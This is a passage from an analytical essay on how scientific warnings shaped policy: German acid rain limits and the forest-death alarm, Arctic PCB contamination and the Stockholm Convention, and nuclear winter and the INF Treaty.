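The Green Party won its first seats in the federal parliament in early 1983, and Sprinz and Wahl rate its influence on acid rain policy as extremely high. It threatened the conservatives as well as the Social Democrats, because it then attracted conservative voters too. However, officials had written the draft ordinance a year earlier, under a government that did not include the Greens. The party had already done well in state elections, so established politicians may have been reacting to the threat it posed. But the Greens could use the issue against them only because scientists had reported that the forests were dying.

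General concern for the environment cannot explain the timing either. Since the early 1970s, between 80 and 90 per cent of West Germans had called environmental protection important, yet West Germany had not adopted strict sulphur limits. The country was also in recession in 1982, so the economy had not made cuts easier. The obvious change was the news that German forests were in danger, which raised the government's estimate of D.

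Commercial interests better explain what West Germany did abroad. Once its power stations had to pay to clean their exhaust gases, its industry was at a disadvantage until competitors faced the same rules, and the government promoted similar limits in the European Community. German firms had also adapted Japanese cleaning technology and could hope to export it, though Sprinz and Wahl found little evidence of how much those firms took part in the decisions. West Germany also had an environmental reason to press its neighbours, because their sulphur fell on its forests.

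The science had less influence on the details of the policy. Von Detten describes the measures as a faster version of existing plans. At a parliamentary hearing in October 1983, experts repeatedly recommended a speed limit on motorways, but the government ignored them.

### The forests that did not die

The general death of forests did not occur. Trees did die over large areas in the Black Triangle, where Poland, East Germany and Czechoslovakia met and power stations burned high-sulphur brown coal. Elsewhere, researchers struggled to show that acid was the cause of the damage. Between 1982 and 1995, German public bodies spent 465 million marks on about 850 research projects, and von Detten mentions a count of 167 competing hypotheses. Most scientists came to think that air pollution contributed alongside drought, frost, pests and poor soils, but they could not agree on how much.

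Scientists also found problems with the main measure of damage. The surveys compared each tree with an ideal one that had all its needles, which rarely exists in nature. Trees shed needles for many reasons, and those that have lost 30 to 60 per cent can still grow at an average rate. In 1996 a study of twelve European countries reported that forest growth was increasing. In 1998 a Swiss forest report concluded that no particular degree of crown thinning separates a healthy tree from a sick one.

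Before West Germany acted, a large Norwegian research programme that ran from 1972 to 1980 had confirmed that acid from distant sources was killing fish, but it found no significant effect on forests. Nobody can be sure what would have happened to German forests without the cuts, and von Detten reports that foresters still disagree. But Ulrich's forecast in Der Spiegel was wrong either way, because he had said that some forests were already beyond saving, even with cleaner air, and they survived.

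Critics call the episode a model case of a false environmental alarm, spread by the press. Opponents of climate policy still cite it, which suggests that an exaggerated warning can weaken later ones. The government's expert council had warned in 1983 that a premature claim of clear cause and effect could backfire on the government and damage the credibility of its clean air policy. Some critics also accuse the scientists of raising the alarm to get research money. Von Detten finds this unconvincing because several of the scientists had raised it in the late 1970s, before the money was available.

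The expert council also supplied the best defence of the policy when it advised the government to demand only cuts that it could still justify if the forest damage turned out to have another cause. By a rough estimate, the 30 per cent cut nearly met this test through reduced damage to buildings and other materials alone. The cut would have cost West Germany about 1.4 billion marks a year. Air pollution was doing 3 to 4 billion marks of damage a year to buildings and materials, by estimates that their authors considered too low. If that damage fell in proportion to sulphur, and neighbouring countries made the same cut, West Germany would save 0.9 to 1.2 billion marks a year. Benefits to health and lakes would then have to cover only the remaining 0.2 to 0.5 billion.

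The ordinance went beyond 30 per cent and cost more, so the case for it depends more on those other benefits, some of which are well documented. Sulphur was acidifying Scandinavian waters regardless of its effect on German spruces, and APIS, a British air pollution information service, reported from a later national review that British soils and fresh waters were slowly recovering. West Germany's decision was defensible whether or not Ulrich was right, because the limits would have been worth having for several reasons. A policy that helped only the forests, such as spreading lime on acid soils, would have been much harder to defend once the forecast had failed.

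### Britain's delay

Britain had the same OECD results as West Germany and belonged to the same convention. *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe* (1983) records that British officials did not believe acidification was a serious problem in Britain, despite reports of damage in some lake areas. Michael Heseltine, the environment secretary, refused to attend the 1982 Stockholm conference. Prime Minister Thatcher later overruled her environment department, and Britain did not sign the Helsinki Protocol.

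Geography explains part of the difference. Prevailing winds carry British sulphur over the North Sea towards Scandinavia, and Britain receives comparatively little from its neighbours. Britain therefore stood to gain less than West Germany from cuts made by other states, and it would have had to pay to clean up many coal-fired power stations, whose owners disputed the science. Britain comes close to providing the comparison that was missing for the invented state in the first section, because it received the same findings about long-range transport as West Germany but had no alarm about its own forests. But the two countries differed in other ways, including their voting systems, which made it much easier for a small party to win seats in West Germany.

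### Critical loads and the RAINS model

A flat 30 per cent cut took no account of where the sulphur fell or what it cost to remove. In the 1980s Nordic officials and scientists promoted basing cuts instead on critical loads, the most deposition that ecosystems can bear over the long term without significant harm. Scientists were sceptical at first, but in 1988 the parties to the convention agreed to use critical loads in the next negotiations and asked every country to map its own.

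Researchers estimate a critical load by choosing a chemical limit and calculating the deposition that would just reach it. For lakes, the limit is usually the water's remaining capacity to neutralise acid. For forests, it is the ratio of aluminium to calcium in soil water, so researchers still relied on the mechanism Ulrich had emphasised even though his forecast had failed.

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, a research centre with members from East and West, had built a computer model called RAINS that could use these maps. The model works in four steps:

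1. It lists the measures each country could take to cut its emissions, with their costs.
2. It uses the blame matrices to calculate how much of each country's sulphur lands in each square of a grid over Europe.
3. It compares the total in each square with the critical load there.
4. It searches for the cheapest combination of national cuts that brings every square down to a chosen target.

Reducing sulphur deposition to the critical load everywhere was not feasible, so the negotiators aimed to close 60 per cent of the gap between 1990 deposition and the critical load.

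Suppose, with invented figures, that a grid square in Sweden receives 12 kilograms of sulphur per hectare a year and can tolerate only 2. Closing 60 per cent of the gap means reducing deposition by 6 kilograms per hectare. Country A can lower deposition there by one kilogram per hectare for 100 million marks. The same reduction would cost Country B 160 million, because less of its sulphur reaches Sweden. The model assigns cuts to A until A's next measure would cost more than 160 million per kilogram, then starts assigning them to B. Two countries with equal emissions can therefore receive very different targets.

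The Oslo Protocol, signed in June 1994, set targets on this basis. Germany's was among the strictest, requiring cuts of 83 per cent from 1980 levels by 2000 and 87 per cent by 2005. The table applies those percentages, and the earlier 30 per cent, to Germany's 1980 emissions. All figures include the former East Germany.

| | SO₂ (thousand tonnes a year) | Change from 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 1980 | 7,517 | – |
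| Level allowed by a 30% cut | 5,262 | −30% |
| Emissions in 1993 | 3,156 | −58% |
| Oslo target for 2000 | 1,278 | −83% |
| Oslo target for 2005 | 977 | −87% |

By 1993 Germany's sulphur emissions were already 2.1 million tonnes below the level that a 30 per cent cut allowed, partly because East German industry had collapsed after 1990. Germany still had to cut almost 1.9 million tonnes more in seven years. Compliance would cost an estimated 4.81 billion marks a year, or about 0.14 per cent of national income, according to the RAINS model. Less than a third of the cost would fall in the east, where replacing old power plants would cut sulphur at no extra cost.

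The model probably changed little for Germany. Seven months before the signing, Germany had announced a cut of 84 per cent by 2000, slightly more than the protocol required, and the government said it could comply without new measures. Britain's position changed more. It had refused a 30 per cent cut in 1985 but now accepted cuts of 50 per cent by 2000 and 80 per cent by 2010. When it accepted these limits, cheap natural gas was replacing coal in British power stations, so they cost Britain much less than they would have in 1985.

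## Arctic contamination and the 2001 Stockholm Convention

Dead fish in Norway did little to change West Germany's policy on sulphur, and the government acted only when it feared for its own forests. The Stockholm Convention, which governments adopted in May 2001 to control a group of toxic chemicals, is harder to explain by fear of damage at home, because its best-known evidence concerned Inuit, the indigenous people of the North American Arctic and Greenland, and most of the states that joined have no territory there. But joining required little change from many of them, because rich countries had already restricted most of the chemicals.

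### How the chemicals reach the Arctic

Persistent organic pollutants (POPs) are carbon-based chemicals that break down very slowly, build up in living tissue, travel far from where people use them, and harm people or wildlife. They include the insecticide DDT and polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), oily liquids that manufacturers used in electrical transformers.

PCBs evaporate slowly from warm soil and water. Wind carries the vapour until it reaches colder air, where it condenses onto snow, soil or the sea. When the weather warms, some of it evaporates again and moves on, a cycle chemists call the grasshopper effect. A typical PCB has a vapour pressure (a measure of how readily it evaporates) roughly twenty times lower at 0°C than at 25°C, so much of what reaches the Arctic stays there. Cold and winter darkness also slow the reactions that break PCBs down.

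Once in the sea, the chemicals collect in fat, because they dissolve in it far more easily than in water. An animal's concentration levels off when it loses as much of the chemical each day as it absorbs. The concentration in its fat, divided by the concentration in the fat it eats, is then

a × f / k

Here f is the fat the animal eats in a day as a share of its own body fat, a is the fraction of the chemical it absorbs, and k is the fraction of the stored chemical it loses each day. Suppose f is 0.02 and a is 0.8. If half the chemical leaves the body in 300 days, k is about 0.0023 and the ratio is about 7. If half leaves in five days, k is about 0.14 and the ratio is about 0.1, so the chemical does not build up.

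The same multiplication happens at each step of a food chain. The figures below are invented.

| Where the chemical is | Multiple of the step before | Parts per billion |
|---|---|---|
| Seawater | – | 0.000005 |
| Plankton fat | 1,000,000 | 5 |
| Fat of fish that eat plankton | 4 | 20 |
| Fat of seals that eat the fish | 7 | 140 |
| Body fat of a woman who eats the seals | 7 | 980 |

The concentration of contaminants in the woman's fat is nearly 200 million times that in the sea. Her breast milk draws on that fat, so a nursing baby feeds one step higher in the food chain. People who live mostly on grain and beef eat from a much shorter chain.

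### The milk samples from northern Quebec

In the late 1980s Éric Dewailly, a public health doctor, was measuring contaminants in the breast milk of women in southern Quebec. He expected milk from the Arctic to serve as a clean comparison, but the milk of 24 Inuit women contained about five times as much PCB as the southern samples. Dewailly, Nantel, Weber and colleagues reported the result in *High levels of PCBs in breast milk of inuit women* (1989).

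A later, larger study, *Breast milk contamination by PCDDs, PCDFs and PCBs in Arctic Québec*, covered 109 samples that Inuit women gave in 1989 and 1990. Concentrations of PCBs and the toxic by-products dioxins and furans were 2 to 10 times those in southern Quebec. In *Inuit Exposure to Organochlorines Through the Aquatic Food Chain in Arctic Québec*, Dewailly, Ayotte and colleagues (1993) compared the milk fat with the fat of local animals and concluded that Inuit mothers had the greatest body burden known to result from exposure to these compounds.

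Like the St. Louis tooth survey, these studies measured exposure and did not show that anyone was ill. The researchers described the 109-sample study as preliminary and said they needed more results before they could advise women about diet or breast-feeding. Dietary advice was hard to give in any case, because seal and whale meat are nutritious and shop food in the Arctic is expensive.

Canada set up its Northern Contaminants Program in 1991 to measure pollutants in northern air, wildlife and people. That year the eight Arctic states also created the Arctic Monitoring and Assessment Programme (AMAP), which published a scientific assessment for governments in 1997. Ministers received the full version the following year at a meeting in Iqaluit, in the Canadian Arctic. According to Down To Earth's *Poisoned land*, it reported PCB levels in Inuit women's milk five times those in southern Canada,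 and levels of the pesticide chlordane ten times as high.

### From Iqaluit to Stockholm

The evidence reached negotiators in two sets of talks. In one, the parties to the 1979 convention on air pollution, which had already produced the sulphur protocols, considered adding a protocol on persistent organic pollutants (POPs). Canada and Sweden led the preparatory work. The resulting Aarhus Protocol of June 1998 covered 16 substances. It applied only to Europe, North America and parts of the former Soviet Union, so it could not stop chemicals from reaching the Arctic from the rest of the world.

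The United Nations Environment Programme ran the other talks, which were global. Its governing council called for action on POPs in 1995 and launched formal negotiations in February 1997. The AMAP assessment came too late to have prompted the talks, but it was available while governments were settling the terms. The milk studies were early enough that they could have influenced both the decision to negotiate and the terms.

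Canada argued for a strong treaty and was the first country to ratify it. The Nordic states also had reasons to support limits. A Swedish chemist had found PCBs in Baltic wildlife in the 1960s, and Denmark is responsible for Greenland, where most people are Inuit. Sweden hosted the signing.

Inuit took part directly in the negotiations. The Inuit Circumpolar Council (2001), which represents Inuit across the Arctic and was then called the Inuit Circumpolar Conference, reports that four northern indigenous organisations in Canada formed a coalition that spoke at every negotiating session, from Montreal to Johannesburg, and that a Russian indigenous association joined them. In 1999 the Inuit gave the United Nations agency a carving of a mother and child, which organisers still often display at the treaty's meetings, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2021), a service that reports on United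 Nations talks. The treaty's preamble mentions the Arctic and its indigenous peoples, which the council says no binding global treaty had done before.

In Inuit Circumpolar Council's *Inuit Applaud Canada's Leadership and the Global Effort to Eliminate Toxic Substances*, Sheila Watt-Cloutier, who led the Canadian Inuit delegation, said the Canadian programme and AMAP had supplied the data "needed to persuade the globe that international action was required". Université Laval's *Open Letter* (2017) told the people of northern Quebec that more than 3,000 of them had taken part in studies over 30 years, and that the information helped to bring about the convention. Many of them must have taken part after the convention was adopted in 2001, and the letter misdates its adoption to 2004, the year it took effect. All these accounts come from people with reason to be proud of the result. They are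 good evidence that negotiators had the data, but weaker evidence that the data changed any opponent's position.

### A small population and a cheap ban

The Arctic findings mattered partly because they were unusually clear evidence of long-range transport. PCBs in a Montreal mother's milk could come from a local factory or a leaking transformer, but northern Quebec had almost no industry, so most of the PCBs there must have come from somewhere else. The findings also showed the limits of national bans, since Canada had already restricted PCBs and its citizens were still absorbing what other countries released.

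Canada's government also pressed the Inuit's case. Norway's had done the same for anglers who lost their fish in the 1970s, but it had to persuade West Germany and Britain to spend billions on power stations. Canada was asking most rich states to commit to measures they had largely taken already.

The twelve original substances were eight pesticides, two industrial chemicals and two groups of by-products. All twelve were on the Aarhus list, so the European states and Canada had accepted limits on them three years earlier. Chemical producers by then sold little of these substances in rich countries, and had more reason to resist the rules for adding new substances than the original list.

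When joining costs a state little, a modest concern can be enough to make it join. Suppose the chemicals do a hypothetical state little harm (D is 2), the treaty would avert half of that harm (r is 0.5), and p is 0.9, so the left side of the joining condition is 0.9. If the state has already banned the chemicals, C might be 0.2, and it joins. If its farmers still depend on them, C might be 10, and even perfect proof of harm would not persuade it to join.

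The treaty's terms fit this explanation. Poorer countries, for which C was higher, received time-limited exemptions and money to help them comply. Governments allowed themselves until 2025 to stop using old electrical equipment containing PCBs, the chemicals at the centre of the milk studies, and until 2028 to deal with the waste.

But low cost does not explain why anyone proposed a global treaty. A rich state that had banned the chemicals and saw no harm from other countries' use of them could have done nothing. The Arctic data provided a reason to act, but they explain Canada's leadership better than the votes of states far from the Arctic. Many of those states had their own evidence, since some of the same pesticides were poisoning farm workers.

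### DDT and malaria

DDT was the chemical that some governments still needed. Health workers spray it on the inside walls of houses, where it kills or repels the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Farmers had once spread DDT over whole fields, but a house with 200 square metres of sprayed surface needs only 400 grams, at 2 grams per square metre.

Evidence from South Africa favoured keeping DDT available for malaria control. The country had replaced DDT with another class of insecticide in 1996. A mosquito species resistant to the replacement returned, malaria cases rose several-fold, and the country went back to DDT in 2000. Negotiators finished the convention's text in Johannesburg that December.

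The Stockholm Convention lists DDT in Annex B, for chemicals to be restricted, instead of Annex A, for those to be eliminated. A state may make or use DDT only to control disease-carrying insects, following World Health Organization guidelines, and only where it has no safe, effective and affordable local alternative. It must also register its use and report on it. The parties review every three years whether states still need the exemption, so better nets or insecticides could end it without a new treaty.

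### The review committee

The convention also has a procedure for adding chemicals as evidence appears. A committee of 31 experts, whom parties nominate from five regions, reviews each proposal. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025) describes its stages:

1. A government nominates a chemical and supplies evidence.
2. The committee screens it. The treaty's tests include a half-life of more than two months in water or six months in soil, a concentration in aquatic animals more than 5,000 times that in the water, and signs of long-range transport and harm.
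3. The committee writes a risk profile, which asks whether the chemical's transport is likely to cause harm serious enough to warrant global action.
4. It then examines substitutes, costs and any uses that are hard to replace.
5. It recommends whether to list the chemical, and the conference of all the parties decides.

The Stockholm Convention's review committee settles whether a chemical is dangerous before it considers what a ban would cost. Under the treaty, a lack of full scientific certainty must not stop a proposal from moving forward. Unlike amendments to the Montreal Protocol, new listings bind most parties automatically after a set period unless they opt out, though some parties chose on joining to be bound only by listings they opt in to.

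The United States signed the Stockholm Convention in 2001 but has never ratified it, largely because Congress could not agree on how chemicals added to the treaty later would affect domestic law. The United States is an observer on the committee that reviews proposed additions.

The process can be slow. The committee began work on a risk profile for short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial additives, in 2006 and recommended listing them ten years later. But the parties have accepted every chemical it has recommended. The bulletin gives the total as 22, which appears to leave out three added in 2025.

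### Exemptions and a deadlock

Those three were the pesticide chlorpyrifos; medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which make plastics flexible; and long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids (LC-PFCAs), which repel water and grease. The parties added all three to Annex A, but with more exemptions than the committee had advised. In the same session they reopened an earlier listing for the first time, to let aircraft makers keep using the plastic additive UV-328 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 28 April*, 2025).

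Timo Seppälä, the committee's Finnish member, said that several governments had examined their uses only after the committee had finished its work, and that some sectors, such as defence, had not supplied information. A network of environmental groups complained that governments had added exemptions "just in case". Parties thus accepted the committee's judgement of the danger but overrode its judgement of which uses they could give up.

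The parties to the Rotterdam Convention, a separate treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, have refused scientific advice more openly. A listing only requires exporters to obtain the importing country's informed consent and doesn't ban the chemical. Yet Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 6–17 June 2022* (2022) records that the parties again failed to list chrysotile asbestos, first proposed in 2006. In 2025, days after governments had agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos under the Stockholm Convention, they could not agree to list it under Rotterdam, according to IISD's *BRS COPs Protect Health and Environment by Making Visible the Invisible* (2025). This is probably partly because Rotterdam listings need consensus, so one objector can block them, while Stockholm allows a three-quarters vote as a last resort.

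The Stockholm committee stalled in October 2025 over brominated dioxins, by-products of burning plastic and electronic waste. Fifteen members wanted to adopt the risk profile and keep collecting data, but the Indian, Chinese and Maldivian members objected. Xuezhi Xiao, the Chinese member, said that the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to proceed, and that researchers had not ruled out local sources. The committee had settled earlier disputes by majority vote, including one over the pesticide endosulfan, but this time it deferred the decision. The treaty's secretariat announced that the experts had agreed the chemicals "meet all the criteria" (BRS Conventions' *Experts defer decision on new dioxins* (2025)), but the bulletin shows that they disagreed about the effects on human health. IISD reports that, as a result, the next conference of the parties will have no new chemicals to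 consider, for the first time since 2009.

A revised profile and two flame retardants were on the agenda for September 2026 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*). Manufacturers have used one of the flame retardants, DBDPE, largely to replace decaBDE, which the parties listed in 2017 (National Law Review's *Potential Listing of Flame Retardants DBDPE and TBPH in Stockholm Convention*).

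## Nuclear winter and arms control in the 1980s

Scientists had to rely on calculations to predict what a nuclear war would do to the climate. In 1983 five American scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities would block the sun and freeze much of the northern hemisphere, an effect they called nuclear winter. One of them, the astronomer Carl Sagan, argued that the superpowers therefore had to scrap more than 90 per cent of their warheads. Other scientists soon predicted much less cooling. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the first to eliminate a whole class of nuclear weapons. Historians still disagree about how much the 1983 calculation influenced either government.

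### From burning cities to failed harvests

The heat from a nuclear explosion can set a city alight, and the blast starts more fires. SCOPE, an international scientific committee that assessed the subject in the 1980s, expected a large nuclear war to cause larger fires than any in history. An intense, flaming fire makes black, sooty smoke and can carry it 5 to 10 kilometres up. There the soot absorbs sunlight, which warms the air around it and leaves the ground below cold and dark. Smouldering fires make more smoke per tonne of fuel, but that smoke is paler, stays lower and blocks less light.

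Smoke also lasts longer at higher altitudes, because rain washes it out of the lower atmosphere but little rain forms near its top. A layer of warm, smoky air above cold ground would suppress the rising currents that produce rain, so the smoke might last even longer.

Crops are sensitive to much smaller temperature drops than these. Sagan's *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, cited estimates that a fall of 1°C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada and that a fall of 12 to 15°C would eliminate the American wheat and maize harvests. Cities hold about a week's food, so survivors would soon depend on stores they could not reach.

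Scientists had overlooked the smoke for decades. Atmospheric tests had not revealed its effect, because the superpowers spread them over many years and set them off above deserts, tundra and coral atolls, where there was little to burn. In 1975 the National Academy of Sciences considered only the dust that explosions would raise, compared it with volcanic eruptions and expected no significant change in climate. According to *Global Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War*, a review by scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks noticed the smoke problem in 1982 while working on a Swedish study of other atmospheric effects.

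### The 1983 paper

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan published *Nuclear winter* (1983) in *Science* that December. They adapted their models of the effects of volcanic dust to several dozen imagined wars. Sagan's article describes five of these wars.

| Scenario | Total yield (megatons) | Explosions | Share of yield on cities and industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5,000 | 10,400 | 20% |
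| Military targets only | 3,000 | 2,250 | 0% |
| Cities only | 100 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Military targets only, with heavy dust | 5,000 | 700 | 0% |
| Largest exchange | 10,000 | 16,160 | 15% |

In the baseline war, average temperatures over land fell by about 35°C and stayed below freezing for more than a month. The abstract gives land temperatures of −15 to −25°C for many wars of several thousand megatons. The most surprising result was that the smallest war also produced months of freezing temperatures, though it used only 100 megatons, or 0.8 per cent of the world's strategic firepower, to burn the centres of 100 cities.

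The smoke estimate multiplies the area that burns by the fuel on each square kilometre and by the share of that fuel that rises as smoke. For the baseline war, Sagan's figures give

Inner cities: 12,000 km² × 100,000 tonnes × 0.011 ≈ 13 million tonnes

Suburbs: 230,000 km² × 15,000 tonnes × 0.036 ≈ 124 million tonnes

Wildfires produced most of the rest of the smoke, which totalled more than 200 million tonnes. The five scientists put the threshold for severe cooling at about 100 million tonnes, so the result depended heavily on how much suburbs would burn, which nobody had measured. If suburbs held half as much fuel as assumed, the total would fall by 62 million tonnes.

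The scenario of a war on cities alone depended on a less visible assumption, that 3.3 per cent of the burned material in inner cities would rise as smoke, three times the share in the baseline war. With the baseline share, the same fires would have produced a third as much smoke, so the claim that a small exchange could trigger nuclear winter was less secure than the claim about a large one.

### Sagan's case for smaller arsenals

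Sagan estimated that 500 to 2,000 warheads would be enough to cause a nuclear winter. The superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads, the kind aimed at each other's homelands, and close to 50,000 nuclear weapons in all. He wanted both countries to go below the threshold so that no accident, misjudgement or mad leader could cause one. A 90 per cent cut would leave 1,800 strategic warheads, still inside his range, and reaching 500 would take a 97 per cent cut. He thought deterrence would survive, since governments in the 1950s and 1960s had considered about a thousand warheads enough to deter an attack.

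The finding also changed the reasoning about a surprise attack. To destroy the other side's missiles, bombers and command posts on land, an attacker would need 2,200 to 4,500 warheads. Sagan argued that an attack of that size could cause a nuclear winter that would ruin the attacker even if the victim never fired back.

Sagan considered other ways to prevent a nuclear winter and rejected them. A treaty against aiming at cities would be impossible to verify, because a crew could change a missile's target within an hour of an inspection. Small, accurate warheads that burrow before exploding would start few fires, but they would also be ideal for a surprise attack. Missile defence would let too many warheads through. He thought even optimists expected 5 to 30 per cent of attacking missiles to reach their targets, and 5 per cent of 18,000 warheads is 900.

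A threshold of this kind reduces the share of the damage that a modest treaty averts, which is r in the joining condition. Halving the strategic arsenals would have left about 9,000 warheads, which by Sagan's figures could still cause the whole catastrophe. The finding therefore supported only a treaty far more drastic than any the two governments were discussing. The threshold was also uncertain by a factor of four, and Barrett's work suggests that this kind of uncertainty makes cooperation especially hard.

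The new evidence raised the expected damage from nuclear war most for countries that had no warheads to give up. American and Soviet leaders already expected a nuclear war to destroy their countries. Sagan warned that India, Brazil, Nigeria or Saudi Arabia could collapse after a nuclear war without a single bomb falling on them. He thought diplomatic and economic pressure from the rest of the world on the nuclear powers "could be at least marginally significant".

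### From winter to autumn

The one-dimensional model in the *Science* paper followed a single column of air from the ground upwards, with no oceans, winds or seasons. Sagan acknowledged that circulation between land and sea might reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent, for instance from 40°C to 30°C. He left this correction out of his policy argument "to provide a small margin of safety". He also left out some effects that would have made the result worse.

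Several groups then ran three-dimensional models with much the same smoke. According to the Livermore review, the average cooling over land was well below the *Science* paper's maximum, although the centres of continents still cooled about as much. In December 1984 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences confirmed that a nuclear winter was possible and stressed the wide uncertainty. The Livermore scientists thought that less than 50 million tonnes of smoke would mainly cool the regions near the fires, and that more than 300 million tonnes would probably darken and chill much of both hemispheres. Between those amounts, where the baseline war fell, the outcome depended on the season, the height of the smoke and many other factors.

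In *Nuclear winter reappraised*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Thompson and Schneider (1986), climate modellers at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, argued that the apocalyptic version of the theory had become extremely improbable. Journalists called their milder forecast "nuclear fall", meaning autumn. *Nuclear Winter: Implications for civil defense*, a later literature review, gives the cooling in three-dimensional models as 15 to 25°C after a summer war and only a few degrees after a winter one. Estimates of smoke were also falling. In 1985 Small and Bush calculated that fires around rural targets would burn 10 to 100 times less fuel than earlier studies had assumed, though other scientists questioned some of their assumptions.

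The charge that the claim went beyond what the models showed is fair on human extinction. Twenty scientists, mostly biologists, wrote in a companion paper that nobody could exclude it, and Sagan repeated the warning to television audiences. In 1986 Thompson said that nothing in his simulations led him to think extinction was a real possibility. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom Sagan had thanked for comments on his article, called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public in his memory. That remark circulates mainly among opponents of the theory, as in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016). Critics also disliked the publicity. Sagan announced the results at a Washington conference on 31 October 1983, while the first journal article, according to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), appeared on 23 December.

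But the revision changed the forecast of famine much less. Cooling of 15 to 25°C after a summer war is still at least as large as the 12 to 15°C that would wipe out American grain. Michael MacCracken, a Livermore physicist who led some of the revised modelling, said in a Retro Report documentary that a nuclear autumn would still have "huge environmental effects" on farming. In the same film, the physicist Frank von Hippel says that much of the public concluded it no longer had to worry. In *Climate and Smoke* (1990), Turco, Toon and colleagues described their 1983 figures as first-order estimates.

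### Washington accepts the theory and keeps the weapons

President Reagan mentioned nuclear winter in a February 1985 interview, saying that "a great many reputable scientists" thought a nuclear war would have no victor because it would wipe out the Earth as people knew it. According to the National Security Archive (2022), which publishes declassified documents, he also called nuclear winter "theoretically possible". But he had declared in April 1982, eighteen months before Sagan's announcement, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", so the theory gave him another argument for a view he already held.

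The Pentagon accepted the theory as valid the next month, and officials used it to defend existing policy. They argued that deterrence mattered more if nuclear war would be even worse than people had thought, and that a system that shot down missiles would prevent the fires. Representative Timothy Wirth drew the opposite conclusion, that the United States should build fewer weapons. The climate models could not settle this disagreement, which was about whether weapons, defences or treaties were more likely to prevent a war. In the joining condition, the Pentagon could accept the new estimate of D in full and still put r close to zero for a treaty.

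US officials did study the consequences of a nuclear winter. In September 1985 the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* described a report that questioned whether civil defence plans, strategy and the choice of targets still made sense. The report did not represent official policy, and a spokesman for the civil defence agency admitted that it had not examined the long-range implications. A 1988 study by several government agencies projected severe disruption of food production and distribution. In 2023, though, a National Academies committee wrote that, to its knowledge, the US government had not studied the subject extensively.

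The historian Lawrence Badash concludes in *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009) that the nuclear winter theory was plausible but had little effect on policy. Knoblauch (2014), reviewing this literature, agrees that Congress was largely unresponsive, even though Sagan hired a public relations firm, toured campuses and spoke to tens of millions of viewers after a television film about nuclear war.

### The theory in the Soviet Union

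Soviet scientists worked on nuclear winter from the start. Vladimir Alexandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, ran an early three-dimensional model that showed temperatures 15 to more than 40°C lower across much of the globe forty days after a war. *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*, an American intelligence assessment (The Black Vault), described Soviet leaders' private views of the theory as "not known". The Pentagon agency responsible for studying nuclear effects paid for a report on how Moscow used the theory, *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* (Goure, 1986). As the word "exploitation" suggests, some Americans saw the Soviet interest partly as propaganda.

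The Soviet government welcomed the theory of nuclear winter as an argument against American weapons but did not want to discuss it with its own citizens. Vladimir Brodsky, a member of an independent peace group in Moscow, demonstrated to publicise it. The state tried him for "aggravated hooliganism" and imprisoned him. Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, uses such episodes to argue that historians have dismissed the theory too quickly, because it influenced the American debate and challenged Soviet secrecy. He also thinks that some Soviet leaders, including Mikhail Gorbachev, took it seriously.

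Badash and Rubinson disagree less than it first appears, because they look for different effects. A theory can change what people argue about and give dissidents a cause without changing the number of missiles. Only the suggestion about Gorbachev contradicts Badash, so the case that nuclear winter influenced policy depends mostly on Gorbachev.

The theory could plausibly have reached Gorbachev through the physicist Evgeny Velikhov. In his article, Sagan thanks Velikhov, among others, for organising independent Soviet checks of the results, and after November 1985 Velikhov belonged to Gorbachev's inner circle of advisers. In a 1994 interview quoted in a Boston Review essay, Gorbachev recalled how he felt on receiving control of the Soviet arsenal, and said, "And I knew the report on 'nuclear winter.'" In the same answer he claimed that a thousandth of the existing weapons could destroy all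 life on Earth, which goes well beyond anything in the 1983 paper. Von Hippel, who worked with Gorbachev's advisers in the 1980s, says Gorbachev testified that the theory affected his concern about the arms race.

In these recollections, Gorbachev is explaining decisions for which much of the world admired him, so what he told his colleagues at the time is better evidence. In the notes the essay quotes from Politburo meetings in March and October 1986, he talks about American missile defence, the cost of another round of the arms race and world opinion, but not nuclear winter. He warned that the Soviet Union would lose such a race because it was "at the limit of our capabilities".

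One argument he made in 1986 resembles Sagan's. He told the former American president Richard Nixon that a weaker country could set off all its weapons on its own territory, which would be suicide but also "a slow killing for the adversary". But he said this shortly after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station that April, and the essay presents it as a lesson of the accident. Radioactive fallout would do the slow killing just as effectively as cold.

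### What else explains the INF Treaty

The main idea of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty predated the theory of nuclear winter. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment of new American missiles in Western Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled the SS-20s and older missiles it had aimed there. The final treaty extended this bargain to intermediate-range missiles everywhere and to shorter-range ones down to 500 kilometres. An account of the treaty therefore has to explain why the Soviet Union accepted in 1987 terms similar to those it had refused for years.

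One reason was the American Pershing II missiles, which began arriving in West Germany in late 1983 and could reach Soviet territory within minutes. In the summer of 1986, a group of Soviet military experts proposed giving up the SS-20s in exchange for their removal. Gorbachev also wanted money for domestic reform, which he could not find while the Soviet Union tried to match every American weapon. The *Boston Review* essay gives more weight to that reform programme and his personality than to the budget, and says that Chernobyl turned disarmament into a moral question for the leadership. Gorbachev also faced little domestic opposition, especially after he purged the military command in 1987.

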